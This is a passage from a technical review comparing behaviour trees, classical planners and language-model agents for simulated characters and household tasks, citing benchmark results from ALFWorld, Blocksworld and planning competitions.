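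Part of this objection also applies to the paper's own agent. Its programmers wrote the five kinds of goal and all the actions in advance, so it can't respond to a gas bottle beside the fire any better than a tree that lacks a branch for it. But they don't have to write out the combinations, such as which obstacle to clear first or which goal matters more when several people are present.

The tested scenes had few combinations. The top of a tree for the firefighter who puts people first could be this short:

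```
Selector
  Sequence
    Condition: Peter is in danger
    Action: take Peter to the safe zone
  Sequence
    Condition: the car is burning
    Action: put out the fire
  Action: wait
```

The goals "take Peter to the safe zone" and "put out the fire" would each correspond to a branch like the ones above. Swapping the order of the two branches produces the firefighter who puts fires first. That character would rescue Peter from a burning car only if the branch for putting out the fire failed, whereas the language model sometimes chose the rescue against its instructions. For the bystander, the tree could replace the strict personality text with one extra condition, which checks that nobody better qualified is present.

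Trainers may prefer this predictability because it lets them give every trainee the same exercise, but a character that always does the same thing may soon look mechanical. Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir didn't run a behaviour tree on their firefighter scenes, so their test doesn't show which matters more. They acknowledge that uncertain behaviour is usually undesirable in game characters, and propose studying a decision tree in which only some leaves call the language model.

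The three decision methods compare as follows:

| | Behaviour tree | Planner with a given goal | Language model choosing a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction to a change | At the next tick, if a condition covers it | After a new search, almost instant in small scenes | After a model call, about half a second in the firefighter agent |
| Predictability | The same facts lead to the same branch | The same facts and goal normally lead to the same plan, but one edit to the domain file can change many plans | A small change to the prompt can change the choice |
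| Finding a mistake | A developer can see which node failed | The plan is readable, but "no plan" doesn't identify the cause | The prompt and reply are readable, but the stated reason may not explain the choice |
| Cost of a decision | A few checks | A search, which can take very long in the worst case | A run of a model with billions of parameters |

A behaviour tree reacts quickly, but only to changes its author anticipated. The first tree above has no condition about Peter, so its firefighter would fetch the extinguisher without considering him. A tree can recheck its conditions and switch actions at every tick because checking takes almost no time. The firefighter agent would have to call the model constantly to reconsider its goal that often.

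### Growing a tree backwards from a goal

A developer doesn't have to choose between hand-written trees and planning. The preconditions and effects in a domain file contain enough information for a program to build a tree by itself. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HBTP*, describe the method for service robots. It starts with the goal and works backwards:

1. Take a set of facts c that the tree should make true. At the start, this is the goal.
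2. Find an action a that contributes to c and deletes none of its facts.
3. Work out what must hold before the action: c′ = PRE(a) ∪ (c ∖ ADD(a)).
4. Add a branch to the tree that checks c′ and then performs a.
5. Repeat with c′ until the initial state contains all the required facts.

For the original burning car, the goal is that the fire is out. To put it out, the firefighter must have the extinguisher and be at L1. Walking from L2 to L1 adds "firefighter at L1" and requires "firefighter at L2", so the next set of conditions is that the firefighter has the extinguisher and is at L2. Repeating this process produces a selector with five branches. The table leaves out the facts that the car is at L1 and that it is burning, both of which hold until the last step.

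| Facts to check, from top to bottom | Action |
|---|---|
| The fire is out | None, because the goal is reached |
| The firefighter has the extinguisher and is at L1 | Put out the fire |
| The firefighter has the extinguisher and is at L2 | Go to L1 |
| The extinguisher and the firefighter are at L2 | Take the extinguisher |
| The extinguisher is at L2 and the firefighter is at L1 | Go to L2 |

The actions, read from the bottom up, are the four-step plan, but the tree can do more than the plan. If a colleague hands the firefighter an extinguisher at L1, the second row applies at the next tick and the firefighter tackles the fire without a new search. If someone takes the extinguisher to a third location, no row applies, the tree fails, and the program has to build a new one. Cai and colleagues keep the branches for other routes that the search explores, so the tree covers more situations.

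Like a classical planner, the search can be sound and complete, but only if the domain model is correct. The resulting tree serves one goal, so an agent that changes its goal needs another tree.

### Adding a language model to tree planning

LLM-OBTEA, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024, divides the work in the same way as the firefighter agent. A language model translates an instruction into a formal goal, and an algorithm called OBTEA builds the behaviour tree with the lowest total action cost for that goal. The model writes the goal instead of choosing one from a list.

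Styrud, Iovino and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Behavior Tree Expansion with LLMs for Robotic Manipulation*, repeated this translation step on LLM-OBTEA's 100 café tasks. They compared the original method, which returns syntax errors to the model for correction, with a newer model and a better prompt:

| Difficulty | GPT-3.5, no corrections | GPT-3.5, up to five rounds of corrections | GPT-4, original prompt | GPT-4, new prompt |
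|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 85% | 91% | 90% | 100% |
| Medium | 77% | 82% | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | 59% | 65% | 86% | 97% |

On the hard tasks, changing the model helped far more than five rounds of syntax corrections. One example in the original prompt paired "turn up the air conditioning" with a higher temperature. GPT-4, like most people, took the phrase to mean more cooling, and then reversed its answers to every temperature request. Styrud and colleagues reworded the example. They seem to have improved the prompt on the same tasks they used for scoring, so the near-perfect results may be somewhat inflated.

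Cai and colleagues used a language model to speed up the search instead. In their largest household domain, with 7,338 possible actions, OBTEA took more than an hour to build a tree. Their program, HBTP, first has a model suggest a likely sequence of actions and list the relevant kinds of action and objects. The search then ignores everything not listed and applies little or no penalty to the suggested actions, so it tries them first. This cut the planning time to about 0.03 seconds, which can't include the time the model took to reply.

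The suggestions can't make the tree violate a precondition, because the search still checks every action, but they can leave out an action that the task requires. With GPT-4o mini, HBTP found a tree for only 53% of tasks in the large domain on the first attempt, and for 83% after up to three rounds of feedback. In a small café domain, the figures were 92% and 99%. Relying on the suggestions also gives up completeness, so when HBTP finds no tree, one may still exist that uses an action the model omitted.

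Styrud and colleagues addressed a different gap, missing preconditions. In one test, a robot has to put a blue cube on a green one, but a red cube is on top of the blue one. Grasping the blue cube fails with the message "No collision free path found". Their system, BETR-XP-LLM, gives the language model this message, a description of the scene and a list of possible preconditions. The model proposes the precondition that nothing is on top of the blue cube. The planner permanently adds this condition to the tree, along with a branch that removes the red cube.

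The model found the missing preconditions in all ten test scenarios, in ten runs each. In one scenario, a cupboard was locked and the only error message was that the robot's arm had exceeded its torque limit. If the locked-room example omitted the precondition that a destination must be unlocked, this method could probably add it. But it would supply only one of the seven changes, because the model chooses from known conditions and the planner from known actions. Someone would still have to define keys and unlocking. Ten scenarios are also too few to show how often a model proposes an unnecessary precondition, which would restrict the robot permanently.

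### Trees that a language model writes itself

These systems date from 2024 and used models that are now old. Two studies from 2026 tested a simpler design in which a language model writes the whole tree without a planner.

Ratnayake and colleagues compared their state machines with the trees of an earlier system, BTGenBot. Both systems had to write plans for a robot that visits up to four points and has alternatives in case it can't reach some of them. Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the state machines succeeded in 90% of attempts and the trees in 54%. The researchers attribute the difference to the simpler meaning of state machines, but their detailed results suggest another explanation:

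| Prompt | Successful state machines | Successful trees |
|---|---|---|
| Without an example | 126 of 150 | 13 of 150 |
| With one example | 145 of 149 | 150 of 150 |

Once the prompt contained an example tree, every tree was correct. Without an example, the state-machine prompt had an advantage because it still described the available building blocks in detail. The results therefore reflect the prompts more than any difference between trees and state machines. They also show that these models can reliably write short trees for simple routes. With an example, writing a tree took 1.5 to 10 seconds on average, depending on the model, which is acceptable once before a task but far too slow for every tick.

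In *ORDER*, Sathi and Tiwari (2026) tested tasks that depend on unfamiliar rules. They invented a world with its own physics and trained small language models on a description of it. The models then had to write behaviour trees that would make a robot handle objects in the safe order under those rules. The trained models answered questions about the world well, but almost none of their trees were valid. After further training on 424 examples of instructions with correct trees, the best models ordered about 85% of object pairs correctly, counting an invalid tree as zero. GPT-4.1 reached 61% when it could look up the rules. Random ordering would score 50%.

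A tree that runs can therefore still be wrong. If a designer had written the ordering rules as preconditions, a tree built by a planner would always follow them. But the designer would have to formalize the rules, and a method that learns them from a text avoids that work.

### Using a planner and behaviour trees together

Neufeld and colleagues used a planner to decide on the main steps and behaviour trees to carry them out. Their hierarchical task network planner breaks a large task into smaller ones according to recipes written in advance. For example, it decides whether a character enters a room through a door or a gate. A behaviour tree then handles the details, such as opening the door if it is closed. The tree also keeps checking the preconditions the planner relied on. The planner makes a new plan only if those preconditions no longer hold or every branch of the tree fails.

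Neufeld and colleagues tested this in a game in which hunters lure zombies into cages. The game had up to nine hunters and up to three rooms with one zombie each, and one hunter had to hold some gates open for another. For comparison, they also had the same planner choose every small step the hunters took, without behaviour trees. They ran each combination of rooms and hunters 20 times to count deaths, then continued until each method had 20 successes.

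The combined version always had fewer plan failures and nearly always finished faster. Overall, fewer of its runs ended with a hunter's death, although the difference was small when two or three hunters had to clear several rooms. With the planner alone, hunters ran to the zombie's expected position. With behaviour trees added, they ran towards its actual position, turned back as soon as it saw them, and had more time to open the cage.

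This is good evidence for adding trees to a planner, but it doesn't show that planners are better than trees. Neufeld and colleagues didn't test trees alone, because they thought the necessary coordination was impossible without some mechanism above the trees. Their planner-only hunters also had no simpler way to adjust a step during execution. A basic walking routine that follows a moving target might have produced part of the improvement.

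The firefighter agent could use the same arrangement. The language model would choose to rescue Peter, the planner would find the four steps, and a small tree would carry out "go to the car", including stepping round a bystander. Someone would have to make sure that each tree achieves the effects listed in the domain file, since the planner relies on them. The Interface would also have to leave minor changes out of the character's memories, or stepping round a bystander could still trigger a model call.

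A behaviour tree can also control when the agent calls the language model. Its first branch could move a character away from flames that come too close, and its last branch could call the model and the planner when no urgent rule applies. The character would then move away at the next tick without waiting for the model's reply. *The mind and the body*, a master's thesis from Aalto University, describes a related design for the survival game Echoshell, in which a language model makes strategic and emotional decisions while a state machine and a behaviour tree control the character during play.

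### What the research on game characters has compared

Researchers have rarely studied these combinations. For their survey *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games*, Mian, Bradbury and colleagues (2026) screened 377 records and analysed 42 papers on non-player characters (NPCs) and similar agents that use language models. Only one of the 42, a simulated job fair called MetaAgents, combines a language model with GOAP, the planning method from F.E.A.R. The firefighter agent isn't in the sample.

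The survey also lists 17 systems under "Planner + LLM", but most of them don't share the firefighter agent's design, because their planner is itself a language model. In DEPS, for example, a language model divides a Minecraft task into smaller goals and revises them after each failure, while a separate controller carries them out. Such a system has no search that guarantees a valid plan.

Mian and colleagues give response times of 2.6 to 15 seconds for GPT-4 and GPT-4o running on remote servers, which would be far too slow for a character in a burning street. The range covers no other models, and only seven of the 42 papers report any times. One agent with its own trained model took 0.58 seconds, close to the firefighter agent's half-second with a small local model. Another system took 147 seconds to generate a behaviour tree. A studio could accept that delay while developing a game, since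 the finished tree runs without the language model.

The comparisons in these papers reveal little about whether language models improve on older techniques:

| Compared with | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| The same system with parts removed | 19 |
| Other machine-learning methods | 9 |
| Scripted dialogue or fixed characters | 7 |
| Human experts | 5 |
| Nothing | 16 |

Removing a part of the system shows whether that part helps, but not whether a behaviour tree would have worked as well. The seven scripted comparisons involve dialogue trees or characters with fixed behaviour, and the survey gives no separate figure for behaviour trees or GOAP. It is therefore common in this field to omit a comparison with behaviour trees, as Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir do.

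The developers could compare the two designs using the scenes they already have. A developer could write behaviour trees for the same five characters, and firefighting instructors could judge recordings without knowing which program controlled the characters. The developers would then add something new, such as the locked door, and record how long it took to update each version. That measurement matters as much as the instructors' judgement, because the main objection to behaviour trees is the work of writing them.

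## How does it compare with agents whose model chooses every action?

Planners and behaviour trees both need someone to describe a character's actions in advance. Many language-model agents work without this. Their model reads the situation, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next, so it both sets the goal and finds the actions to reach it, which a planner would otherwise do.

### The ReAct loop

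The best-known version of this design is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At each turn, the model writes either an action or a thought, which can be any text. An action goes to the environment, which returns an observation. A thought doesn't change the environment, but it is added to the text the model reads at the next turn.

At the burning car, the model might first reason that the firefighter needs an extinguisher. It would then send the firefighter to L2, read that an extinguisher is there, and continue until the fire is out. It could choose the same four actions as the planner. But a planner finds the whole sequence before the first action starts, whereas a ReAct agent takes each action without checking that a workable sequence follows.

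An infeasible action can slip in at any turn:

- The model writes a command that the environment doesn't recognise.
- It names an object that isn't there.
- It overlooks a precondition, such as having the extinguisher in hand.
- It loses track of an earlier change and tries, for example, to pick up something the character is already carrying.

In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, an agent that wrote no thoughts kept acting as if there were a pepper shaker in a sink when there wasn't. Writing thoughts helps the model keep track, but the full ReAct agent, which writes them, also sometimes got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

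Nothing in the loop checks an action before the agent takes it. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) uses a ReAct prompt with an instruction to mention only objects that appear in the current observation. Grounding restricts a planner in much the same way, but a language model can fail to follow the instruction.

### ALFWorld, a household with hidden objects

Much of the evidence about the two designs comes from a simulated household. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turned a visual simulator into a text game with matching rooms and objects. In a typical opening, shown in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), the agent sees an armchair and a coffee table and has to put a pillow in the armchair. The agent has ten kinds of command, such as going to a piece of furniture, opening it, taking an object, or heating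 an object with a microwave.

There are six types of task. The agent has to put an object somewhere, do the same with two objects, examine an object under a lamp, or clean, heat or cool an object before putting it in its place. The usual test set contains 134 games in rooms that don't occur in the training games.

The opening text lists the furniture but not what is in or on it, so the agent has to search. This is awkward for a classical planner, which reports that no plan exists if the task involves, say, a tomato whose location is missing from the problem file.

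Two other features of ALFWorld affect the comparison. Shridhar and colleagues define the rules of each game in PDDL, which favours planners because a planner that uses the same domain file has a perfectly accurate domain model. Such accuracy is rare elsewhere. Mistakes also have mild consequences, which helps ReAct agents. After an impossible command, the game displays "Nothing happens" and continues.

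Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on ALFWorld with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The prompt contained two worked examples of the same type of task. The agent solved 71% of the games with the best of six sets of examples and 57% on average. When the agent acted without writing thoughts, its best result was 45%.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed ReAct's success to how closely the worked examples resembled the test tasks, not to alternating thoughts and actions. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could affect the results. The examples probably served as an informal domain model, since they showed the agent which steps a task of that type requires.

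### LLM-DP: guess, plan, look and plan again

Dagan, Keller and Lascarides (2023), in *Dynamic Planning with a LLM*, gave the choice of actions in ALFWorld to a planner. A person supplies the PDDL domain file, and their agent, LLM-DP, works as follows:

1. **Translate the task.** GPT-3.5 turns the instruction into a PDDL goal, with three worked examples as a guide.
2. **Guess the unseen facts.** The agent keeps a list of places where each object could be. GPT-3.5 picks a plausible place for each relevant object, such as the fridge for a tomato. The agent repeats this to get three complete guessed worlds.
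3. **Plan.** A classical planner looks for a plan in each guessed world.
4. **Act.** The agent chooses the shortest of the plans and takes its next action.
5. **Update.** The agent records the action's effects and whatever it now sees. If the fridge contains no tomato, it crosses the fridge off the list. New information leads to new guesses and new plans.

LLM-DP solved 96% of the 134 games, whereas ReAct solved 53% with the same language model. In the games they solved, LLM-DP took 13.16 actions on average and ReAct took 18.69. Over the whole test set, LLM-DP used 633,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes), and ReAct used 9.16 million.

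Dagan and colleagues also tried replacing the model's guesses with random ones. Success stayed at 96%, the average number of actions rose only to 15.02, and token use fell by another 90%. The agent's reliability therefore came mostly from the planner and from crossing off places it had already searched. Good guesses shorten the search, but if a tomato is in one of ten places, an agent that searches them in random order without repeating any still finds it after 5.5 places on average and ten at most.

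The planner couldn't prevent every failure. About 3% of the goal translations didn't work. In other cases, the agent guessed a world in which the goal was already satisfied, so the planner had nothing to do. The burning-car example has the same problem if the initial state omits the fire.

The comparison also put ReAct at some disadvantage. Dagan and colleagues' version did worse than the original did on an older model. They attribute this to the conversational style of GPT-3.5, which tended to write fluent sentences instead of the exact commands the game accepts. Some of the gap between 53% and 96% therefore comes from formatting errors, which newer models could avoid without a planner.

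### Other ways to plan with unseen facts

LLM-DP fills in a complete world before it plans. *MemPlan* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) instead makes each guess a step in the plan. If the task requires an object that the agent hasn't seen, the program adds a placeholder for it to the problem file, in an imaginary location called limbo. A special action then lets the planner assume that the object is in a particular place. In the paper's treasure-hunt game, this action moves the object from limbo to the room the agent is in, provided the agent hasn't searched that room yet.

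The planner can now find a complete plan, such as going to the kitchen, finding the tomato there and taking it to the fridge. MemPlan carries out only the first action, reads the reply and plans again.

To try likely places first, MemPlan gives each assumption a cost:

cost = 1 + 10 × max(0, 0.5 − s)

Here, s is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the place and what the agent has seen around it match the description of the goal and the missing object. MemPlan assigns a cost of 1 to a place that scores 0.5 or more, 3 to one that scores 0.3, and 6 to one that scores 0. When a search fails, MemPlan excludes that place from all later plans, so misreading the reply can permanently rule out the right place, as Song and Hoehndorf acknowledge.

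They tested the parts separately on seven text-game tasks. With equal costs for all places, the agent still scored perfectly but needed 38 steps instead of 31. The score fell from 1.00 to 0.64 without the memory of failed searches, and it fell to 0.27 without placeholders. As with LLM-DP, remembering failed searches mattered for success, while good guesses mainly saved steps.

A more cautious agent makes no assumptions and plans only as far as the next unexplored room. Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches, testing each with a language model writing the actions and with the model writing PDDL for a planner. Some prompts in their navigation task included statistics, such as that one room lies west of another 83% of the time. The PDDL-writing agents treated these statistics almost as facts. Standard PDDL cannot mark a fact as 83% likely, so the model has to include it or leave it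 out.

Using a planner also didn't guarantee fewer failed attempts. In Huang and colleagues' household task, the PDDL-writing agents had many more failed attempts than the agents whose model wrote the actions directly. In the navigation task, one model often failed to update the agent's own location in the PDDL, so the planner started from the wrong room. LLM-DP avoids this mistake by using the known effects of each action to update its record of the world.

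Huang and colleagues recommend making assumptions when the agent has reliable background knowledge and mistakes are easy to undo, such as when browsing a familiar website. They recommend caution for a laboratory procedure. They also tested a compromise in which the agent starts with assumptions and becomes cautious after a set number of failures. The compromise reduced failed attempts with hardly any extra model calls when the model wrote the actions itself.

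### How the gap closed

Song and Hoehndorf compared MemPlan with other agents on ALFWorld's 134 test games. One of them, PDDLEGO+, has a language model write the PDDL files and revise them as the agent explores.

| Agent | What finds the actions | Games solved | Average steps | Tokens for all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with GPT-3.5 | Language model | 54% | 18.7 | 9.16 million |
| LLM-DP with GPT-3.5 | Planner | 96% | 13.2 | 0.63 million |
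| ReAct with GPT-4o | Language model | 83% | 38.2 | 5.07 million |
| ReAct with GPT-5.1 | Language model | 98.5% | 10.9 | 2.74 million |
| PDDLEGO+ with detailed error messages | Planner | 94.8% | 14.3 | 2.31 million |
| MemPlan | Planner | 100% | 6.9 | 0.91 million |

The first two rows match Dagan and colleagues' results from 2023, apart from the rounding of ReAct's success rate. With GPT-5.1, ReAct solved 132 of the 134 games, slightly more than LLM-DP solved with the much weaker GPT-3.5. On this test, a planner is no longer necessary for a high success rate, but it still saves tokens. ReAct with GPT-5.1 used more than four times as many as LLM-DP and three times as many as MemPlan. MemPlan's tokens also cost less to produce because its model has only 7 billion parameters. Training that model took about 500 hours of graphics-card time, which the table doesn't include.

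The step counts are harder to compare because the first two rows include only successful games, while the others also include failed ones, which could last up to 150 steps. If both of GPT-5.1's failures ran to that limit, its successful games took about 8.8 steps on average.

MemPlan's average of 6.9 commands per game is remarkably low. Even an agent that knew where everything was would need about four commands to put one object in its place, six if it also had to clean, heat or cool the object, and eight to place two objects. The average for this mix of games would be roughly five and a half. That would leave MemPlan little more than one command per game for opening containers and searching in the wrong places. An independent repeat of the experiment would be useful.

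Song and Hoehndorf also helped their agents avoid infeasible actions. If a game could list the commands it currently accepted, as ALFWorld can, every agent received the list. The game rejected only 3% of the commands from ReAct with GPT-4o, so infeasible commands can't explain most of its failures. *HarnessX* (2026), a study of automatic improvements to agent software, attributes 89% of ALFWorld failures to searching in an inefficient order or running out of steps, and only 4% to confusing similar objects. A program that remembers where the agent has looked could prevent some of these failures without a planner.

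The gap hasn't closed for every model. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini solved only 39% of the games. It completed 96% of the tasks that involved just moving an object but none that involved cleaning one, which suggests that the model consistently got some of the game's rules wrong. The six models in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) solved between 39 and 64%. Format problems also persist. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 kept repeating commands that ALFWorld didn't recognise, so their ReAct agents received no score.

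Training can close the gap even for a small model. In *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model reached 96.1% on ALFWorld through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives rewards for success. MemPlan's translation model started from the same base model. Developers can thus give a small model a planner and a domain file, or train it to choose the actions itself. Training requires a simulator and does not guarantee that the model's next action is feasible.

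MemPlan kept a clearer lead over ReAct on Robotouille, a set of simulated cooking tasks. When each action took effect immediately, MemPlan completed 71% of the tasks and ReAct with GPT-5.1 completed 64%. When some effects took time and the agent could do other things while it waited, MemPlan completed 41% and ReAct 25%. LLM-DP, which also uses a planner, did worse than ReAct in both versions, at 58% and 19%, so having a planner wasn't enough by itself to beat ReAct.

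None of these experiments tests the whole design of the firefighter agent. The instruction always states the goal, so the language model never has to choose between rescuing a person and putting out a fire.

### Fifty tasks with hidden rules

ALFWorld lets an agent try again after an impossible action. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can't. It models 50 tasks in PDDL but gives the language models only descriptions in ordinary English. The tasks involve stacking blocks, moving balls with two grippers, delivering packages, distributing traffic among servers and assigning hospital beds. Ten of the 50 have no solution.

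The researchers tested the language models in two ways. In the first, the model had to write a complete plan or state that none existed, and a validator checked its answer against the hidden PDDL. In the second, an agent acted one step at a time, with tools for reading the rules, inspecting the current state, taking an action and declaring the task finished or unsolvable. An action whose preconditions didn't hold ended the attempt, but a call that named an unknown object only produced an error message.

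One server task shows how an attempt can end. Server 1 and server 2 each handle one unit of traffic, and a third unit is waiting. The goal is for server 1 to handle all three units and for server 2 to be off. The shortest solution has four steps:

1. Remove the unit from server 2.
2. Assign it to server 1.
3. Assign the waiting unit to server 1.
4. Switch off server 2.

An agent that starts by switching off server 2 fails at once, because it can only switch off a server that has no traffic. As with "put out the fire", the action is right but comes too early.

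The study tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, in versions from July and August 2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.0 Flash, from around the start of 2025. All four were well out of date when the study appeared. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 among the leading models released in July 2026. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues left out models trained to reason at length before answering because they wanted to test prompts and agent designs that supply the reasoning from outside the model.

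They ran each model once on every task with six ways of prompting for a complete plan and three kinds of step-by-step agent, for 1,800 attempts in total. GPT-4o had the best result with both approaches. It solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78%) when prompted to reason before giving a complete plan, and 16 (40%) as a step-by-step agent using ReAct. These percentages are rough because there were only 40 tasks and one run of each, but all four models did worse when they acted step by step.

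Acting step by step didn't have to be harder. An agent could read the whole task with four calls, work out a complete plan internally, carry out its n actions and declare the task finished. That takes n + 5 calls, and the call limit was always high enough for any plan the models had written successfully. The researchers therefore conclude that the agents' own behaviour caused the drop. They suspect that the agents committed to actions before they had a complete plan.

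On solvable tasks, 84% of the step-by-step agents' failed attempts ended when the agent tried an action whose preconditions weren't met. The agents could inspect the current state before every action, but did so before only 7.3% of actions. Adding a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action, made little difference to these failures. The critic read the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the state itself.

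The models correctly labelled impossible tasks as impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), and 13 of those 32 came from a single task in which no gripper could pick up a ball. They labelled a solvable task as impossible just once in 1,440 attempts.

These results are weak evidence about current models, especially since ReAct did much better on ALFWorld with GPT-5.1 than with GPT-3.5. Ending the attempt after one infeasible action is also stricter than the rule in most simulations. But it resembles situations where such an action does real damage, and an ALFWorld success rate doesn't measure how often an agent would make that kind of mistake.

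### Which of these failures would a planner remove?

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used breadth-first search on the PDDL models to find a shortest plan for each of the 40 solvable tasks. A suitable planner with those files could therefore solve all 40, while the best language model solved 31. The planner would never take an action whose preconditions weren't met, and given enough time to search, it could also prove that the other ten tasks are impossible.

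A planner would also prevent the agent from stopping too soon. In five of GPT-4o's 40 ReAct attempts on solvable tasks, every action was feasible but the agent didn't complete the task.

However, the planner would have an unfair advantage in this comparison, because the language models had to work out the rules from English. If a language model first had to translate those rules into PDDL, some plans would fail. Even with PDDLCoder's best model, 9% of the plans failed in an independent simulation. A fairer experiment would give both kinds of agent the same English description and count translation failures too.

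A planner can't correct a misunderstood goal. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) describes a task in which an agent must clean a bar of soap and put it in the basin of a bathtub. DeepSeek's agent put the soap in "Bathtub" when the task required "BathtubBasin". The action was feasible, but it didn't complete the task. If a model made the same mistake while writing a PDDL goal, the planner would return a valid plan for putting the soap in the wrong place.

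The agent in which Gemini 3.8 chose every action had one advantage here. It first made the same mistake of putting the soap in the bathtub, but then moved it to the basin. An agent that follows a planner would normally stop once the soap was in the bathtub, because that would satisfy its formal goal. To recover, it would have to call the language model again to revise the goal.

Designers can also keep the step-by-step agent and add a validator that checks each action before the agent takes it, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend. In the server task, the validator would block the attempt to switch off server 2 and report that the server still has traffic. The model could then try something else, although the study didn't test whether it would find the right action. Like a planner, the validator needs a domain model. It also checks only the next action, so the agent could still use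 up its only extinguisher on the wrong fire.

### When is choosing every action the better design?

A planner can't help if nobody has a usable domain model. Writing one is worthwhile for a training simulation that will run hundreds of times with the same few actions. It is harder to justify for a one-off task, especially if the agent can undo its mistakes. Large environments are difficult even when the rules are known. Xu and colleagues observe that most methods that connect language models to PDDL are still limited to small problems and struggle with many objects.

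Tools with unpredictable results are also a poor fit for a planner. Yao and colleagues gave a ReAct agent three actions for answering questions with Wikipedia: search for a page, look up a phrase on it, and give the final answer. A PDDL action could list having read a page as an effect, but not the page's contents, and the next useful search usually depends on those contents. In a sample of wrong answers, Yao and colleagues found no made-up facts or reasoning from ReAct, whereas these accounted for 56% of the wrong answers from a model that reasoned without looking anything up. ReAct's most common problem was faulty reasoning, including getting stuck in repetition.

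Some goals are hard to state formally. WebShop, another of Yao and colleagues' tests, is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products. A price below $140 is easy to write into a formal goal, but one customer wants a "space-saving" bench, and the agent has to judge from the dimensions whether a product qualifies. ReAct bought a fully suitable product in 40% of cases, and human experts did so in 60%. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters, trained with the method from *Depth Before Breadth*, later reached 80%, although the two studies may not have used identical test conditions.

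An agent whose model chooses every action can also respond to situations for which nobody has defined a goal. For example, a ReAct agent playing the firefighter could carry away the gas bottle beside the burning car, even though the published agent's list of goals doesn't include moving it.

A planner is the more natural choice for the rest of the car-fire scene because the simulation supplies all the facts, there are only a few kinds of action, and the goals are easy to state formally. A ReAct character would need at least one model call per action. At half a second per call, a four-step plan would involve about two seconds of waiting in total. The published agent may save fewer calls than this suggests, because its model often chooses a goal again after the character's own actions.

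## Do the strongest models still need a separate planner?

An agent that chooses one action at a time can fail because it starts acting before it has a complete plan. A language model can instead write the whole plan first, as a planner does. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models can't do this reliably.

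Kambhampati and colleagues found that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid on tasks like those in planning competitions. On Blocksworld, a standard domain about stacking blocks, the best model they tested, Claude 3 Opus, solved 59% of the tasks. When they gave the actions and facts misleading names, no model solved more than 5%, although the renaming doesn't make the tasks harder for a planner. They concluded that the models mostly recalled plans similar to ones in their training data.

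They also argued on theoretical grounds that a language model takes the same time to produce each token, however hard the question, whereas hard planning problems take much more work to solve than easy ones. This argument has less force against newer models that reason at length before they answer, because they can produce more tokens for harder problems. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro did so very regularly in Blocksworld, using about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan.

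### Proposing plans for a checker

Kambhampati and colleagues didn't want to drop language models from planning. In their design, LLM-Modulo, the model proposes plans and other programs, called critics, check them:

1. The language model reads the task and writes a complete plan.
2. The critics examine the plan.
3. If every critic responsible for correctness accepts it, the agent can use the plan.
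4. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

For tasks in PDDL, the main critic can be VAL, the standard plan validator. VAL starts from the initial state and takes each action in order, checking that its preconditions hold and then computing the next state from its effects. After the last action, it checks whether the final state satisfies the goal. VAL doesn't have to compare alternatives, so a plan of n steps requires only n action checks and one goal check.

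Suppose the model's first plan for the burning car is "put out the fire". VAL rejects it because the firefighter has no extinguisher. The model might then propose going to L2, taking the extinguisher and putting out the fire. That plan fails at the third step because the firefighter is at L2 and the car is at L1. Once the model adds a step to walk back to L1, VAL accepts the plan.

In the firefighter agent, the language model supplies a goal and the planner does all the searching, whereas LLM-Modulo leaves the search to the model. LLM-Modulo is sound because its critics reject invalid plans, but it finds a plan only if the model eventually proposes a valid one. It can, however, handle requirements that are awkward to state in PDDL. For example, one critic can check a traveller's budget and another can check whether the trip is varied enough, and neither has to be able to plan a trip.

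GPT-4-era models solved 82% of problems in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a parcel-delivery domain, when given up to 15 rounds of feedback from the plan checker VAL. But a checker can't help much if the model never proposes a plausible plan, and the models solved only about 10% of problems in the version of Blocksworld with misleading names.

*EvoPlan* (2026) describes a system that searches over a population of candidate plans. It reports success rates of 98 to 100% in ordinary Blocksworld with three open-weight models run on the researchers' own hardware.

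### Gemini 3.1 Pro against the competition winners

The strongest evidence against the older view comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), whose latest version includes Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper tests models on 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Many of the tasks are very large, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld, compared with at most five in PlanBench.

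Each model received the PDDL domain and problem files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The planners ran on a single processor core, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The best of them was Scorpion Maidu, which had won the competition's track for finding any valid plan.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
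|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
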